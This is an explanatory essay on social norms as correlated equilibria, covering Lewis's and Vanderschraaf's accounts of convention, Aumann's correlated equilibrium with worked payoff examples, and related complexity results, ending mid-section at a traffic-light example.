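# Social norms as correlating devices: how shared signals coordinate people on one equilibrium

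## Why do incentives alone not settle how people will behave?

Social norms are the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies, such as how close to stand in conversation, whether to return a favour, and who gives way on a narrow path. Philosophers and economists study them largely with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Many social situations have several stable ways for everyone to behave, and people's interests do not determine which of these they will follow. One family of theories holds that a norm selects one of these ways, much as a traffic light does at a crossroads. Drivers who see red expect the crossing traffic to move, so stopping is their best choice even though the light cannot physically stop them. Game theorists call this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium.

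### A game with two good answers

In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), John Nash defined a game as a set of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a function that gives every player a numerical payoff for each combination of strategies. In the simplest games a strategy is a single choice, and in longer ones it is a complete plan for every situation the player might face. The payoffs stand for everything a player cares about, not only money, because a perfectly rational player might accept a smaller sum out of concern for the other player's income, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005).

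The usual example has the dated name "battle of the sexes". In the version from Bernd Lahno's *Norms as Equilibria* (2016), a survey of rational-choice theories of norms, Adam and Berta want to spend the evening together but cannot arrange where. Adam prefers a wrestling match and Berta prefers a film, but each would rather attend the other's choice together than their own alone. Adam's payoff comes first in each cell below.

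| | Berta: wrestling | Berta: film |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam: wrestling** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Adam: film** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. If Adam and Berta both go to the wrestling, neither gains by switching to the film alone, because Adam's payoff would drop from 2 to 0 and Berta's from 1 to 0. Both going to the film is also an equilibrium, for the same reason.

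In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. Each uses a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each choice, and a player will mix two choices only if their expected payoffs are equal. If Berta goes to the wrestling with probability q, Adam expects 2q from the wrestling and 1 − q from the film, which are equal when q = 1/3. By the same calculation for Berta, Adam must go to the wrestling with probability 2/3. They meet with probability 4/9, half of that at each place, so each expects 2/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1 = 2/3. This is less than the 1 that the less favoured player gets in either of the other two equilibria.

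Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, but not that it has only one. He called a game "solvable" only if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that players can each take their part from a different equilibrium and the result is still an equilibrium. Adam and Berta's game is not solvable in this sense. If Adam plays his part in the wrestling equilibrium and Berta plays hers in the film equilibrium, they spend the evening apart, which is not an equilibrium.

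Adam and Berta cannot use the payoffs alone to settle on one of the two pure equilibria, in which both go to the wrestling or both go to the film. Adam may think the wrestling is the natural choice because he likes it more, but Berta can say the same of the film. Swapping the two names and the two venues leaves the payoff table unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs that leads both to the wrestling becomes an equally good argument for the film. Only the mixed equilibrium stays the same under this swap. If they go only by the payoffs, it is therefore the best available solution, even though both like it least of the three equilibria.

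Some games with several equilibria are less evenly balanced. Nash's paper contains a game close to this one, with the same payoffs for meeting but unequal penalties for missing each other, and he remarked that empirical tests showed a tendency toward one of its equilibria. He didn't explain why, but one possible reason is that its choices are safer, since they give both players a higher average payoff against a partner who tosses a coin. Incentives can therefore tilt the outcome when a mistake lowers a player's payoff more under one choice than another. Choosing the safer option doesn't help Adam and Berta, because it sends him to the wrestling and her to the film.

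### A game with one bad answer

In the prisoner's dilemma the difficulty is of another sort. The police question two prisoners separately, and each must either cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing. With the payoffs that Lahno uses, the table is this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection dominates because it earns more whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Incentives therefore do settle how people will behave in this game. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

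Incentives settle it only if the two never meet again. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability ρ, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A player who keeps to this rule earns 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − ρ). A player who defects from the start earns 5 and then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + ρ/(1 − ρ). Cooperation does at least as well when ρ is 1/2 or more. But constant defection by both is still an equilibrium, and so are many patterns in between. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists believed it in the 1950s before anyone had published a proof. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Robert Aumann supplied the precise statement on which later work rests in 1959. If the game repeats without end and players care about their long-run average,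 then any average payoffs that the game can produce are equilibrium payoffs, as long as no player gets less than the others could force on them. In this game that minimum is 1. Averages of 3 each qualify, and so do averages of 4 and 1.5, which result if the players cooperate in one round, let the same player exploit the other in the next, and keep alternating. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but the players again face Adam and Berta's problem of choosing among equilibria, now with infinitely many to choose from.

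### Picking one equilibrium

The economist Thomas Schelling looked beyond payoffs to explain how people choose among equilibria. The Academy's account describes experiments in which he asked two of his students or colleagues to name a positive whole number each and offered both an award if the numbers matched. The game has as many equilibria as there are numbers, all equally good, yet most people named 1. It stands out because it is the smallest, and each player can guess that it stands out for the other. Schelling called such equilibria focal. He doubted that theory alone could identify them, and compared the attempt to proving by logic that a joke must be funny.

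The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling in *Convention* (1969), where he asked how people solve a coordination problem that comes up again and again. Earlier writers had often traced conventions to an agreement, open or tacit. This cannot be the whole story, least of all for language, since people would need a language in which to agree on one. David Hume had already seen an alternative in the eighteenth century: two men in a boat fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything. Lewis made the idea exact. On his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) sets out, a regularity R in the behaviour of a population in a recurring situation is a convention if and only if, in every instance of the situation:

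1. all the members of the population follow R;
2. each of them counts on the others to follow it;
3. they rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. if all but perhaps one person conform, everyone wants that last person to conform too;
5. there is another regularity, incompatible with R, that everyone would want to see followed on the same terms;

and all of this is common knowledge in the population. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow for occasional exceptions.

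In a Nash equilibrium, I do not want to change my own behaviour; clause 4 adds that I do not want you to change yours either. Driving on the right meets this condition because a single driver on the left endangers everybody. Clause 5 reflects the idea that conventions are arbitrary. In his foreword to Lewis's book, W. V. Quine identified conventionality with "a certain indifference", in that the red light could have meant "go" for all we care. Clause 3 limits the account to situations where interests mostly coincide, though the word "roughly" allows some conflict. One example from this tradition is a telephone call that is cut off. If both people ring back, both find the line engaged; if neither does, they do not talk; and each would prefer the other to pay for the call. The payoffs are those of the battle of the sexes with the choices relabelled, and a custom that the original caller rings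 back would solve the problem.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Each student may have heard the news privately and believe that nobody else has. Once one student says it aloud, everybody knows that everybody knows. These layers of knowledge matter for coordination, as when a couple lose each other in a department store with four floors. Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there. She will go only if she expects him to, so he must also expect her to expect it, and so on. Common knowledge that both will go to the second floor removes these doubts.

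Lewis started from a public fact, such as the announcement in the classroom. Everyone has reason to believe it, it gives everyone reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it too, and everyone draws the same conclusions from it. The endless hierarchy then consists of beliefs that people would have reason to form if they thought about it, so nobody has to hold infinitely many beliefs, which would be impossible. Lewis came to regret the term "common knowledge", because what people take for granted together need not be true. Some critics, including Ken Binmore, reject the common knowledge condition altogether. Tyler Burge attacked a related condition, that people must know of an alternative to their convention. He argued that an isolated people who believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language still speak it by convention. These objections have changed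 the details of Lewis's account more than its outline. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), a note by a philosopher of convention, still describes it as arguably the received view.

### Conventions and social norms

A convention would be enough for Adam and Berta, but not for the prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes conventions from social norms by whether following them serves a person's immediate interest. Someone who wants to be understood by users of a sign language has every reason to use the same signs, and needs no further motive once enough others follow the convention. A social norm, in the narrower sense that theorists contrast with convention, usually requires people to do something that does not serve them at that moment. The standard case is a norm of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the belief that others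 will comply may even discourage compliance, because on the payoffs above, defection gains 2 against someone who cooperates and only 1 against someone who defects.

A norm of cooperation cannot be an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma if people play it once and care only about the payoffs in the table. Theorists who see norms as equilibria have to change one of those conditions. Lahno shows that when the game is repeated, a rule such as "cooperate with known cooperators" is one of many equilibria, and people who share the rule know which one to play. This explanation works best in small groups whose members meet often and can see what the others do. It is less convincing when people keep to a norm even though they are anonymous and will never meet again, as often happens. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri changes the other condition, holding that a norm alters what people want.

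The line between conventions and norms is not perfectly sharp. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one goes against what others expect and want, and they will reproach him for it. Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough. She describes a circle of friends where people ought to send a thank-you note after a dinner party, but hardly anyone does. By Lewis's definition, the convention no longer exists because too few people follow it, yet it seems natural to say that it still holds and that guests who send no note are breaking it.

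Lahno also uses the battle of the sexes to show that a norm can be stable while favouring one side. If everyone knows that couples in this position go where the man prefers, Adam and Berta will both go to the wrestling, and Berta will have no reason to stay away, however unfair she finds the rule. Describing norms as equilibria identifies what a norm must be like to last, but leaves open which of the possible norms a society will have and how it comes to have it.

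The rule about the man's preference, like "wrestling on weekdays, film at the weekend" and "wherever we did not go last time", ties the choice to a fact that is not in the payoff table: the sex of the players, the day of the week, or what happened before. Each of these facts is a signal that both players can see. What do people gain by acting on a shared signal that they could not get by always meeting in the same place? And if many signals would work, who or what determines which one they use?

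## What is a correlated equilibrium, and how does a signal create one?

Suppose Adam and Berta toss a coin every week and go to the wrestling if it lands heads and to the film if it lands tails. After the toss, neither gains by going to the other place alone, so both keep to the plan. Each expects a payoff of 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium. Their payoffs add up to 3, as they would if the couple always went to the wrestling, but with the coin they share it equally on average.

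In a mixed equilibrium, the players' random choices are independent. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, dropped this restriction by letting players base their choices on random events that they observe together or in part. Forges and Ray (2024), in a retrospective with the same title, point out that Aumann mainly wanted to know what happens when players tie their choices to events whose probabilities they may disagree about, such as horse races and elections. Correlated equilibrium came from the special case in which they agree.

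### Recommendations and obedience

In the simplest illustration, a mediator draws one combination of actions from a probability distribution that all the players know, then privately tells each player which action is theirs. The players are free to do something else. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to follow every recommendation they might receive, as long as the others follow theirs. Anything that sends the signals on which players act is called a correlating device. The mediator is one example, and a coin or a calendar can also serve as one.

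Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, wrote this definition as a list of inequalities, here called obedience conditions. For two players they need only a few symbols. Let p(j, k) be the probability that the device recommends action j to player 1 and action k to player 2. Let u₁(j, k) and u₂(j, k) be the two players' payoffs when they take those actions. Then p is a correlated equilibrium if and only if

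Σₖ p(j, k) × [u₁(j, k) − u₁(q, k)] ≥ 0 for all actions j and q of player 1, and

Σⱼ p(j, k) × [u₂(j, k) − u₂(j, r)] ≥ 0 for all actions k and r of player 2.

The square bracket in the condition for player 1 is what he gains by obeying the recommendation j instead of switching to q, if player 2 plays k. He does not know k, so he averages over the possibilities, with Σₖ adding up the terms for every k. After hearing j, he gives k the probability p(j, k) divided by the total probability of hearing j. That total is the same positive number in every term, so multiplying the sum by it does not change whether the sum is negative, and gives the inequality above.

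Signals in ordinary life are rarely recommendations and more often facts, such as the day of the week or who arrived first. Aumann's 1974 definition allowed for signals of any kind, and the obedience conditions cover all of them. Suppose Berta goes to the film on Saturdays and Sundays because it is her best choice on each day. If she knew only that it was one of those two days, the film would still be her best choice, because her gain from choosing it is at least zero on each day and therefore at least zero on average. A mediator can therefore replace any signal with a recommendation of the action it would lead each person to choose, and people will still obey. Aumann credits a conversation with Lloyd Shapley for making this equivalence clear to him. People act the same way in both cases, but those who receive the richer signal may hold different beliefs when they choose.

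### The game of chicken

Aumann's standard example is a game of chicken. Two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each can hold back or push ahead. Driver 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Driver 2: hold back | Driver 2: push ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: hold back** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Driver 1: push ahead** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver pushes ahead and the other holds back. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver holds back with a probability x that makes the other indifferent. Holding back has an expected payoff of 6x + 2(1 − x) and pushing ahead has one of 7x, and the two are equal when x = 2/3. Each driver's expected payoff is then 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and the drivers collide one time in nine.

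If both drivers see a fair coin toss and play one pure equilibrium on heads and the other on tails, each has an expected payoff of (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5. The coin treats the drivers equally and prevents collisions, but it gives a slightly lower expected payoff than the mixed equilibrium because the drivers never both hold back. *Quasi-Conventions* (Skyrms 2023) mistakenly gives the mixed equilibrium's payoff as 4 1/3, which makes the coin look better.

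A device that gives the drivers different information can do better than either. A third person puts cards marked A, B and C in a hat and draws one at random. She tells driver 1 only whether the card is A, and driver 2 only whether it is C. Driver 1 pushes ahead if the card is A, driver 2 pushes ahead if it is C, and each holds back otherwise. The drivers never collide, and each of the other three outcomes has a probability of 1/3.

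When driver 1 learns that the card is not A, it is equally likely to be B, in which case driver 2 will hold back, or C, in which case she will push ahead. If he holds back as planned, he expects 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 2 = 4. If he pushes ahead instead, he expects 1/2 × 7 + 1/2 × 0 = 3.5. When he learns that the card is A, he knows that driver 2 will hold back, so he gets 7 by pushing ahead and would get 6 by holding back. He does best to follow the plan in both cases, and so does driver 2, whose position is symmetric. Before the draw, each driver expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

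In the 1974 version, each player had a third action, which removes the two lopsided equilibria. The best Nash equilibrium then gives each player 14/3, while the three-card device still gives each player 5, so both players prefer it to every Nash equilibrium.

The drivers cannot just agree to hold back every time. Suppose the device recommends holding back to both with probability a, sends only driver 2 ahead with probability b, sends only driver 1 ahead with probability c, and sends both ahead with probability d. The obedience conditions reduce to a ≤ 2b, a ≤ 2c, 2d ≤ b and 2d ≤ c. The conditions on a mean that a driver who hears "hold back" must face a high enough risk that the other is pushing ahead. Under these conditions, the device with the highest combined payoff has a = 1/2, b = c = 1/4 and d = 0, and gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25. But it leaves no margin, because a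 driver who hears "hold back" expects 14/3 whether he obeys or not. With the three cards he loses by disobeying, and Skyrms counts this strictness as the strong form of stability.

### Public and private signals

If the third person announced the card to both drivers, nothing would change on A and C. On B, each would know that the other was about to hold back and would push ahead to get 7 instead of 6. The plan works only because a driver told to hold back on B cannot rule out that the other has been told to push ahead.

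The same reasoning applies to any game. After a public signal, all players have the same information about it, and anything else they use to decide is independent of what the others use. For each value of the signal, each player must then be choosing a best reply to the others' independent choices, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. As the signal changes, the players move among Nash equilibria, and their average payoffs are averages of Nash payoffs. In chicken, the two drivers' payoffs add up to 9 in each pure equilibrium and to 28/3 in the mixed one, so no public signal can raise the total above 28/3, while the cards raise it to 10.

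A signal is public if everyone can infer all of it, even if each person sees only part. At a crossroads each driver sees only the light on their own side, but red on one side means green on the other, so both drivers know everything the lights show. Traffic lights therefore keep drivers to the two equilibria in which one goes and the other waits. Those two equilibria are enough at a real crossing, where a collision is far worse than a wait. In the crossing game of *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (2022), a driver who goes while the other stops gains 1, and each driver loses 99 in a collision.

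Public signals are also enough for Adam and Berta, because no outcome of their game gives them a combined payoff above 3. Private signals help in chicken because the outcome with the highest total, 12, is not an equilibrium, and the drivers reach it a third of the time when they use the cards. In many other games, private signals add nothing. Forges and Ray list two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and Cournot's oligopoly with linear demand, a standard model of competing firms. The Cournot model's only correlated equilibrium is its Nash equilibrium.

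A player can benefit from not having information that the others have. In a three-player game from Aumann's 1987 paper, players 1 and 2 each have two actions and player 3 picks one of three payoff tables. If he picks the middle table, everyone gets 2 when players 1 and 2 match and nothing when they do not. For each of the two ways they can match, a different outer table gives player 3 a payoff of 3 and the others nothing. Players 1 and 2 toss a coin that player 3 cannot see and use it to decide which way to match. Player 3 expects only 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 from either outer table, so he picks the middle one and all three get 2. No Nash equilibrium of this game gives any player more than 1. If player 3 could see the coin, he would pick the outer table that gave him 3, so the arrangement would no longer be an equilibrium.

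### Why no signal rescues the prisoner's dilemma

Take the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 3 or 0 for cooperating and 5 or 1 for defecting, depending on whether the other cooperates. Let x be the probability that a device recommends cooperation to both players, and y the probability that it recommends cooperation to player 1 and defection to player 2. Player 1's obedience condition for "cooperate" is

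x × (3 − 5) + y × (0 − 1) ≥ 0.

Both terms on the left are negative unless x and y are zero, so the device can never recommend cooperation to player 1. The same argument applies to player 2. In the only correlated equilibrium, both players always defect. This holds for any kind of signal, because the obedience conditions cover all of them. More generally, a correlated equilibrium never recommends an action if another action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do.

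In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players toss a coin to decide which of them will defect while the other cooperates, each expects 3, more than the 2 they would get if both cooperated. Both would welcome this plan before the toss, but the player who then has to cooperate gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting.

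Players could also commit themselves before they hear the recommendation. Skyrms compares this to replacing the mediator with an arbitrator, who takes the decision out of the players' hands if they accept her in advance. A distribution that every player would accept in this way, if the others did, is a coarse correlated equilibrium. He takes an example from Moulin and colleagues in which two people contribute x and y to a common good and get x + 4y − (x + y)² and 4x + y − (x + y)². The loser of a coin toss contributes 1 and the winner contributes nothing. Each expects (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 before the toss, and neither can do better by refusing the plan while the other accepts it. After the toss, the loser would rather contribute 0.5 and get 0.25 than contribute 1 and get nothing, so the plan is not a correlated equilibrium and works only if something makes the loser contribute 1.

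Even this weaker requirement does not make cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who expects the other to leave the choice to the arbitrator does better by refusing and defecting, unless the arbitrator was going to choose defection for both anyway. Signals therefore cannot replace the two remedies described earlier, repeating the game or changing what people want.

### The set of all correlated equilibria

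Each obedience condition is linear in the probabilities, so if two distributions satisfy all the conditions, any weighted average of them does too. The correlated equilibria of a game therefore form a convex set, defined by a finite number of linear inequalities. The Nash equilibria of a game need not form a convex set. An equal mix of Adam and Berta's two pure equilibria is a shared coin toss, which they cannot reproduce by choosing independently. If each tossed a separate coin, they would spend half their evenings apart.

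Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which a player's recommendation carries no information about the others'. In chicken, the mixed equilibrium has a = 4/9, b = c = 2/9 and d = 1/9, which meets all four obedience conditions with equality. Nash proved that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so every finite game also has a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Schmeidler (1989), and Nau and McCardle (1990) in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, proved this without Nash's theorem, using only the linear inequalities.

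Because the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities, a computer can find one by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear limits, if the game is small enough to write out as a table. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). The same method finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which in chicken is the device that gives each player 5.25.

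Finding a Nash equilibrium seems to be much harder than finding a correlated equilibrium. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved that the problem is complete for a class called PPAD even with two players, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one.

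This advantage may not extend to games that are too large to write out. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, proved that in some games with very large sets of strategies, finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, at least if the answer must be a list of manageable length. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in the draft *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, consider games in which players move in sequence and the mediator recommends a complete plan before play begins. They show that finding a correlated equilibrium is then no harder than the hardest problems in PPAD, and just as hard if the list must be short. So a planner could quickly work out the best rule for a single crossing, but might not be able to for a long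 series of interactions.

### Aumann's theorem of 1987

Mediators and coins don't explain why people who have neither should be in an equilibrium. Aumann found the usual argument for Nash equilibrium circular. Player 1 will play his part only if he expects player 2 to play hers, which she will do only if she expects him to play his. Aumann wrote that many people would find this "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". He started instead from the Bayesian view that a rational person assigns a probability to everything they are unsure of, including what other people will do, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

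His model begins with a list of possible states of the world. Each state specifies everything a player might be uncertain about, including each player's action. All the players start with the same probabilities for the states, an assumption called the common prior. Each player then learns something that rules out some of the states, and each knows their own action. A player is rational at a state if, given what they know there, no other action has a higher expected payoff. The theorem is that if every player is rational at every state, the probabilities of the joint actions form a correlated equilibrium.

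Aumann's proof takes fewer than a dozen lines, and its main idea is to treat the state of the world as the mediator. The common prior gives the probability of each state, and the action a player takes in a state serves as that player's recommendation. Driver 1 may hold back in several situations. In one he has heard an engine racing on the far side of the bridge, and in another he has recognised a driver who never gives way. Because he is rational, he expects at least as much from holding back as from pushing ahead in every situation in which he holds back. His expected gain over pushing ahead, multiplied by the probability of each situation and added up, is therefore not negative. This total is exactly the left side of his obedience condition for "hold back". The same argument applies to every action of every player.

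Each player in this model makes a definite choice without having to randomize, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about that choice. The players' choices can be correlated even if they do not conspire. In Aumann's example, a third player knows that two others went to the same business school but not what the school teaches, so he expects them to act alike but cannot predict how.

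Aumann argues that players still have a choice in a model whose states include their actions, because a state describes the world from the standpoint of an outside observer, who does not know what the players will want to do. Each player has to take this standpoint too, because the others are uncertain about him and he needs to work out what they expect.

The theorem's most important assumption is the common prior, which supplies the single distribution p that appears in every player's obedience conditions. Without it, each player has their own distribution, and the remaining assumptions imply very little. Aumann illustrates this with a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and sound play gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of −1. Each player also has two riskier actions. If both players choose one of these, player 1 wins 9 from player 2 if they match,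 and player 2 wins 9 from player 1 if they do not. If player 1 believes that they will match with probability 2/3, and player 2 believes that they will match with probability 1/3, each expects to win 3 from the other. Both are rational given their beliefs, but their beliefs cannot both be right.

Aumann defends the common prior by distinguishing probabilities from tastes. Tastes are personal, but people ask experts for probabilities and criticise wishful thinking. He sees no rational basis for two people to disagree if they have always had the same information. Other theorists dispute this, which matters directly for Gintis's theory of norms. Nau and McCardle reach a similar conclusion from the weaker assumption that the players' behaviour should not let an outsider make a guaranteed profit by betting against them.

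Players must be rational at every state, including states that do not occur, so that no situation in the sum contributes a negative gain. If driver 1 pushed ahead foolishly in just one possible state, his obedience condition for "push ahead" might fail, even if that state never occurred. Driver 2 may be unable to rule that state out, so it affects what she should do. Aumann points out that whatever holds at every state is common knowledge, so this requirement amounts to common knowledge that everyone is rational. The proof also needs the seemingly trivial assumption that players know their own actions, because a driver can compare holding back with pushing ahead only in situations where he knows that he is about to hold back.

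None of these assumptions picks out a particular equilibrium. The converse of the theorem also holds, so rational players with a common prior can produce any correlated equilibrium of a game. In the construction, the states are the mediator's possible draws, and each player knows only their own recommendation. In chicken, a world in which driver 2 always gives way is therefore as consistent with rationality as one in which the drivers use the three cards. These worlds differ in the prior and in what each person knows, and Aumann treats both as given. His theorem shows that rational people with a common prior play a correlated equilibrium, but which one depends on the facts they notice and on what they expect of each other when they notice them.

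Even when everyone knows about a signal, they may not follow it. In *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023) add a device like the three cards to a game of chicken. The drivers get 8 each if both hold back and nothing if they collide. If only one pushes ahead, that driver gets 10 and the other gets 3. In the enlarged game, each driver chooses among four plans: follow the device, do the opposite, always hold back, or always push ahead. If both follow the device, each expects 7, and this is an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for either driver always to push ahead and the other always to hold back, because a driver who expects the other to push ahead whatever the device shows has no reason to look at it.

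## How does Vanderschraaf define convention as a correlated equilibrium?

Lewis's definition excludes some customs that look like conventions, because it requires that once everyone else conforms, everybody wants the last person to conform too. Suppose that at the narrow bridge in the game of chicken, everyone knows that northbound drivers push ahead and southbound drivers hold back. A northbound driver gets 7, a southbound driver gets 2, and either would get less by breaking the custom alone. But if the northbound driver held back, the southbound driver would get 6 instead of 2. She would prefer that he break the custom, so it is not a convention by Lewis's definition.

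As Skyrms points out, this requirement isn't needed to explain why a convention lasts. The northbound driver keeps to the custom because holding back would lower his payoff by 1, whatever the southbound driver wants.

Customs about property often have this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention gives an example from the economist Robert Sugden. Two people want the same item, worth 2, and each can fight or back down. If both back down, they share it. The custom is to fight if you already have the item and back down if you don't. The entry gives each person 1/2 after a fight, but with that payoff fighting would always be better than backing down, so newcomers would ignore the custom. The example works if each gets, say, −1 from a fight. The newcomer then gets 0 by backing down and −1 by fighting, while the possessor gets 2 by fighting and 1 by backing down.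 Each does best to follow the custom if the other does, although the newcomer would prefer that the possessor back down.

Customs that depend on an outside event fit Lewis's definition only if the theorist redescribes the game. Lewis treated "stop on red, go on green" as a single strategy, which makes obeying a traffic light a Nash equilibrium of a larger game. A theorist can redescribe any correlated equilibrium this way, but each new signal requires a new game. If the game stays fixed and drivers choose only between stopping and going, obeying the light is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

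### The definitions of 1995 and 1998

In 1995 the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf proposed that a convention is a correlated equilibrium that meets a "public intentions criterion", which requires that each person wants their intended action to be common knowledge. Adam and Berta's coin toss meets this criterion because, after heads, each intends to go to the wrestling and wants the other to be certain of their intention.

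The southbound driver does not want this. If the northbound driver feared that she was about to push ahead, he would hold back, and she could then hold back too and get 6. The three-card device also fails the criterion, because a driver told to hold back does better if the other driver does not know this. The 1995 definition therefore covers signals but leaves out many cases of conflicting interests.

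Vanderschraaf's definition of 1998 covers both. An arrangement is a convention if it is "conditionally self-enforcing", which means that:

1. each person has a decisive reason to do their part, if they expect everyone else to do theirs;
2. with different expectations, some people would have had a decisive reason to do something else;
3. these facts are common knowledge.

A decisive reason makes the action strictly better than any alternative, so a convention is a strict correlated equilibrium plus common knowledge. The definition no longer requires people to have similar preferences or to care whether others conform.

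The second condition serves the same purpose as Lewis's clause about alternatives. Mutual defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a strict equilibrium, but each player does better by defecting whatever they expect the other to do, so it is not a convention, just as eating and sleeping are not.

The condition also helps with a puzzle that the Stanford entry takes from the philosopher Seumas Miller. Two hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hares gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Miller thinks that hunting stag together can be a convention. Lewis's definition does not allow this. It requires an alternative convention, and hunting hares does not qualify because a hare hunter does not care what the other hunts. On the 1998 definition, hunting stag qualifies because a hunter who expected the other to hunt hares would hunt hares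 too. But hunting hares then also qualifies, which Miller finds counterintuitive.

The common knowledge requirement excludes cases in which people coordinate for the wrong reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge illustrates Lewis's argument for this with the couple who lose each other in a department store. Suppose Liz and Robert each go to the second floor because each believes the other goes there mindlessly, like an automaton. They meet, but only because both are wrong about each other. Correcting this belief is not enough, since Liz might still believe that Robert takes her for an automaton, and the same mistake could occur at any higher level of belief about each other's beliefs.

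That entry, which Vanderschraaf co-wrote, also treats private recommendations in a game of chicken as a convention. Each player gets 3 if both hold back and nothing if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, that player gets 4 and the other gets 2. A friend hides a pea under one of three shells and privately tells each player what to do, as with the three cards. Each player then expects 3. The entry presents this as better than any average of Nash payoffs and lists the mixed equilibrium's payoff as 4/3. But with the payoffs in its table, the mixed equilibrium gives 8/3 and a public coin toss also gives 3. The private recommendations are still a convention by the 1998 definition, since each player would expect less by disobeying. They have no advantage over the coin toss in this game, unlike in Aumann's version.

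### Conventions of justice

Allowing for conflict matters most for justice, where people's interests often diverge. Vanderschraaf (2018) argues in *Strategic Justice* that justice is a body of special social conventions. The idea is ancient, but in his view it never became central to philosophy because philosophers understood convention poorly. Sugden (2019) describes the book as a synthesis of twenty years of papers in his review, *Peter Vanderschraaf, Strategic Justice*.

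Two people must divide a sum of money. Each names a share, and both get what they ask for if the shares fit within the total, but otherwise neither gets anything. Any division that uses up the whole sum and gives both people something is a strict equilibrium, because a person who asks for less gets less and one who asks for more gets nothing. By the 1998 definition, a 90–10 split can therefore be a convention, just as an equal split can.

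A theory of justice needs a further reason to prefer one division. Vanderschraaf defends the egalitarian solution, which gives both people the same gain from reaching an agreement. Its best-known rival, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the two gains. If a pound is worth twice as much to Berta as to Adam, Nash's solution divides the money equally, while the egalitarian solution gives Adam two-thirds so that both gain the same. *Convention, correlation and consistency* (2021) supports Vanderschraaf's criticism of the arguments for Nash's solution, but points to weaknesses in his case for the egalitarian one.

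### Why strictness matters

In an equilibrium that is not strict, at least one person could switch to another action without doing worse, and this is true of every mixed equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium of chicken, a driver has no incentive to keep to the equilibrium proportions of pushing ahead and holding back, and if he starts to push ahead every time, the other driver should always hold back. Skyrms notes that Binmore nevertheless drops the strictness requirement so that mixed equilibria can count as conventions.

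With signals, strictness determines how much doubt a convention can withstand. Suppose a driver who hears "hold back" thinks there is a probability e that the other driver ignores the device and always holds back. With the three cards, he expects 4 + 2e from obeying and 3.5 + 3.5e from pushing ahead, so he obeys as long as e is below 1/3. With the device that has the highest combined payoff, he expects 14/3 + (4/3)e from obeying and 14/3 + (7/3)e from pushing ahead, so any doubt of this kind makes him disobey. That device satisfies the obedience conditions but is not a convention in Vanderschraaf's sense, because the two choices have equal expected payoffs when e is 0.

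### A traffic light with an all-red phase

Lahno uses the example of a road crossing to show that a signal can support behaviour that would not be an equilibrium without it. Driver 1 travels north and driver 2 travels west.

| | Driver 2: stop | Driver 2: go |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: stop** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Driver 1: go** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

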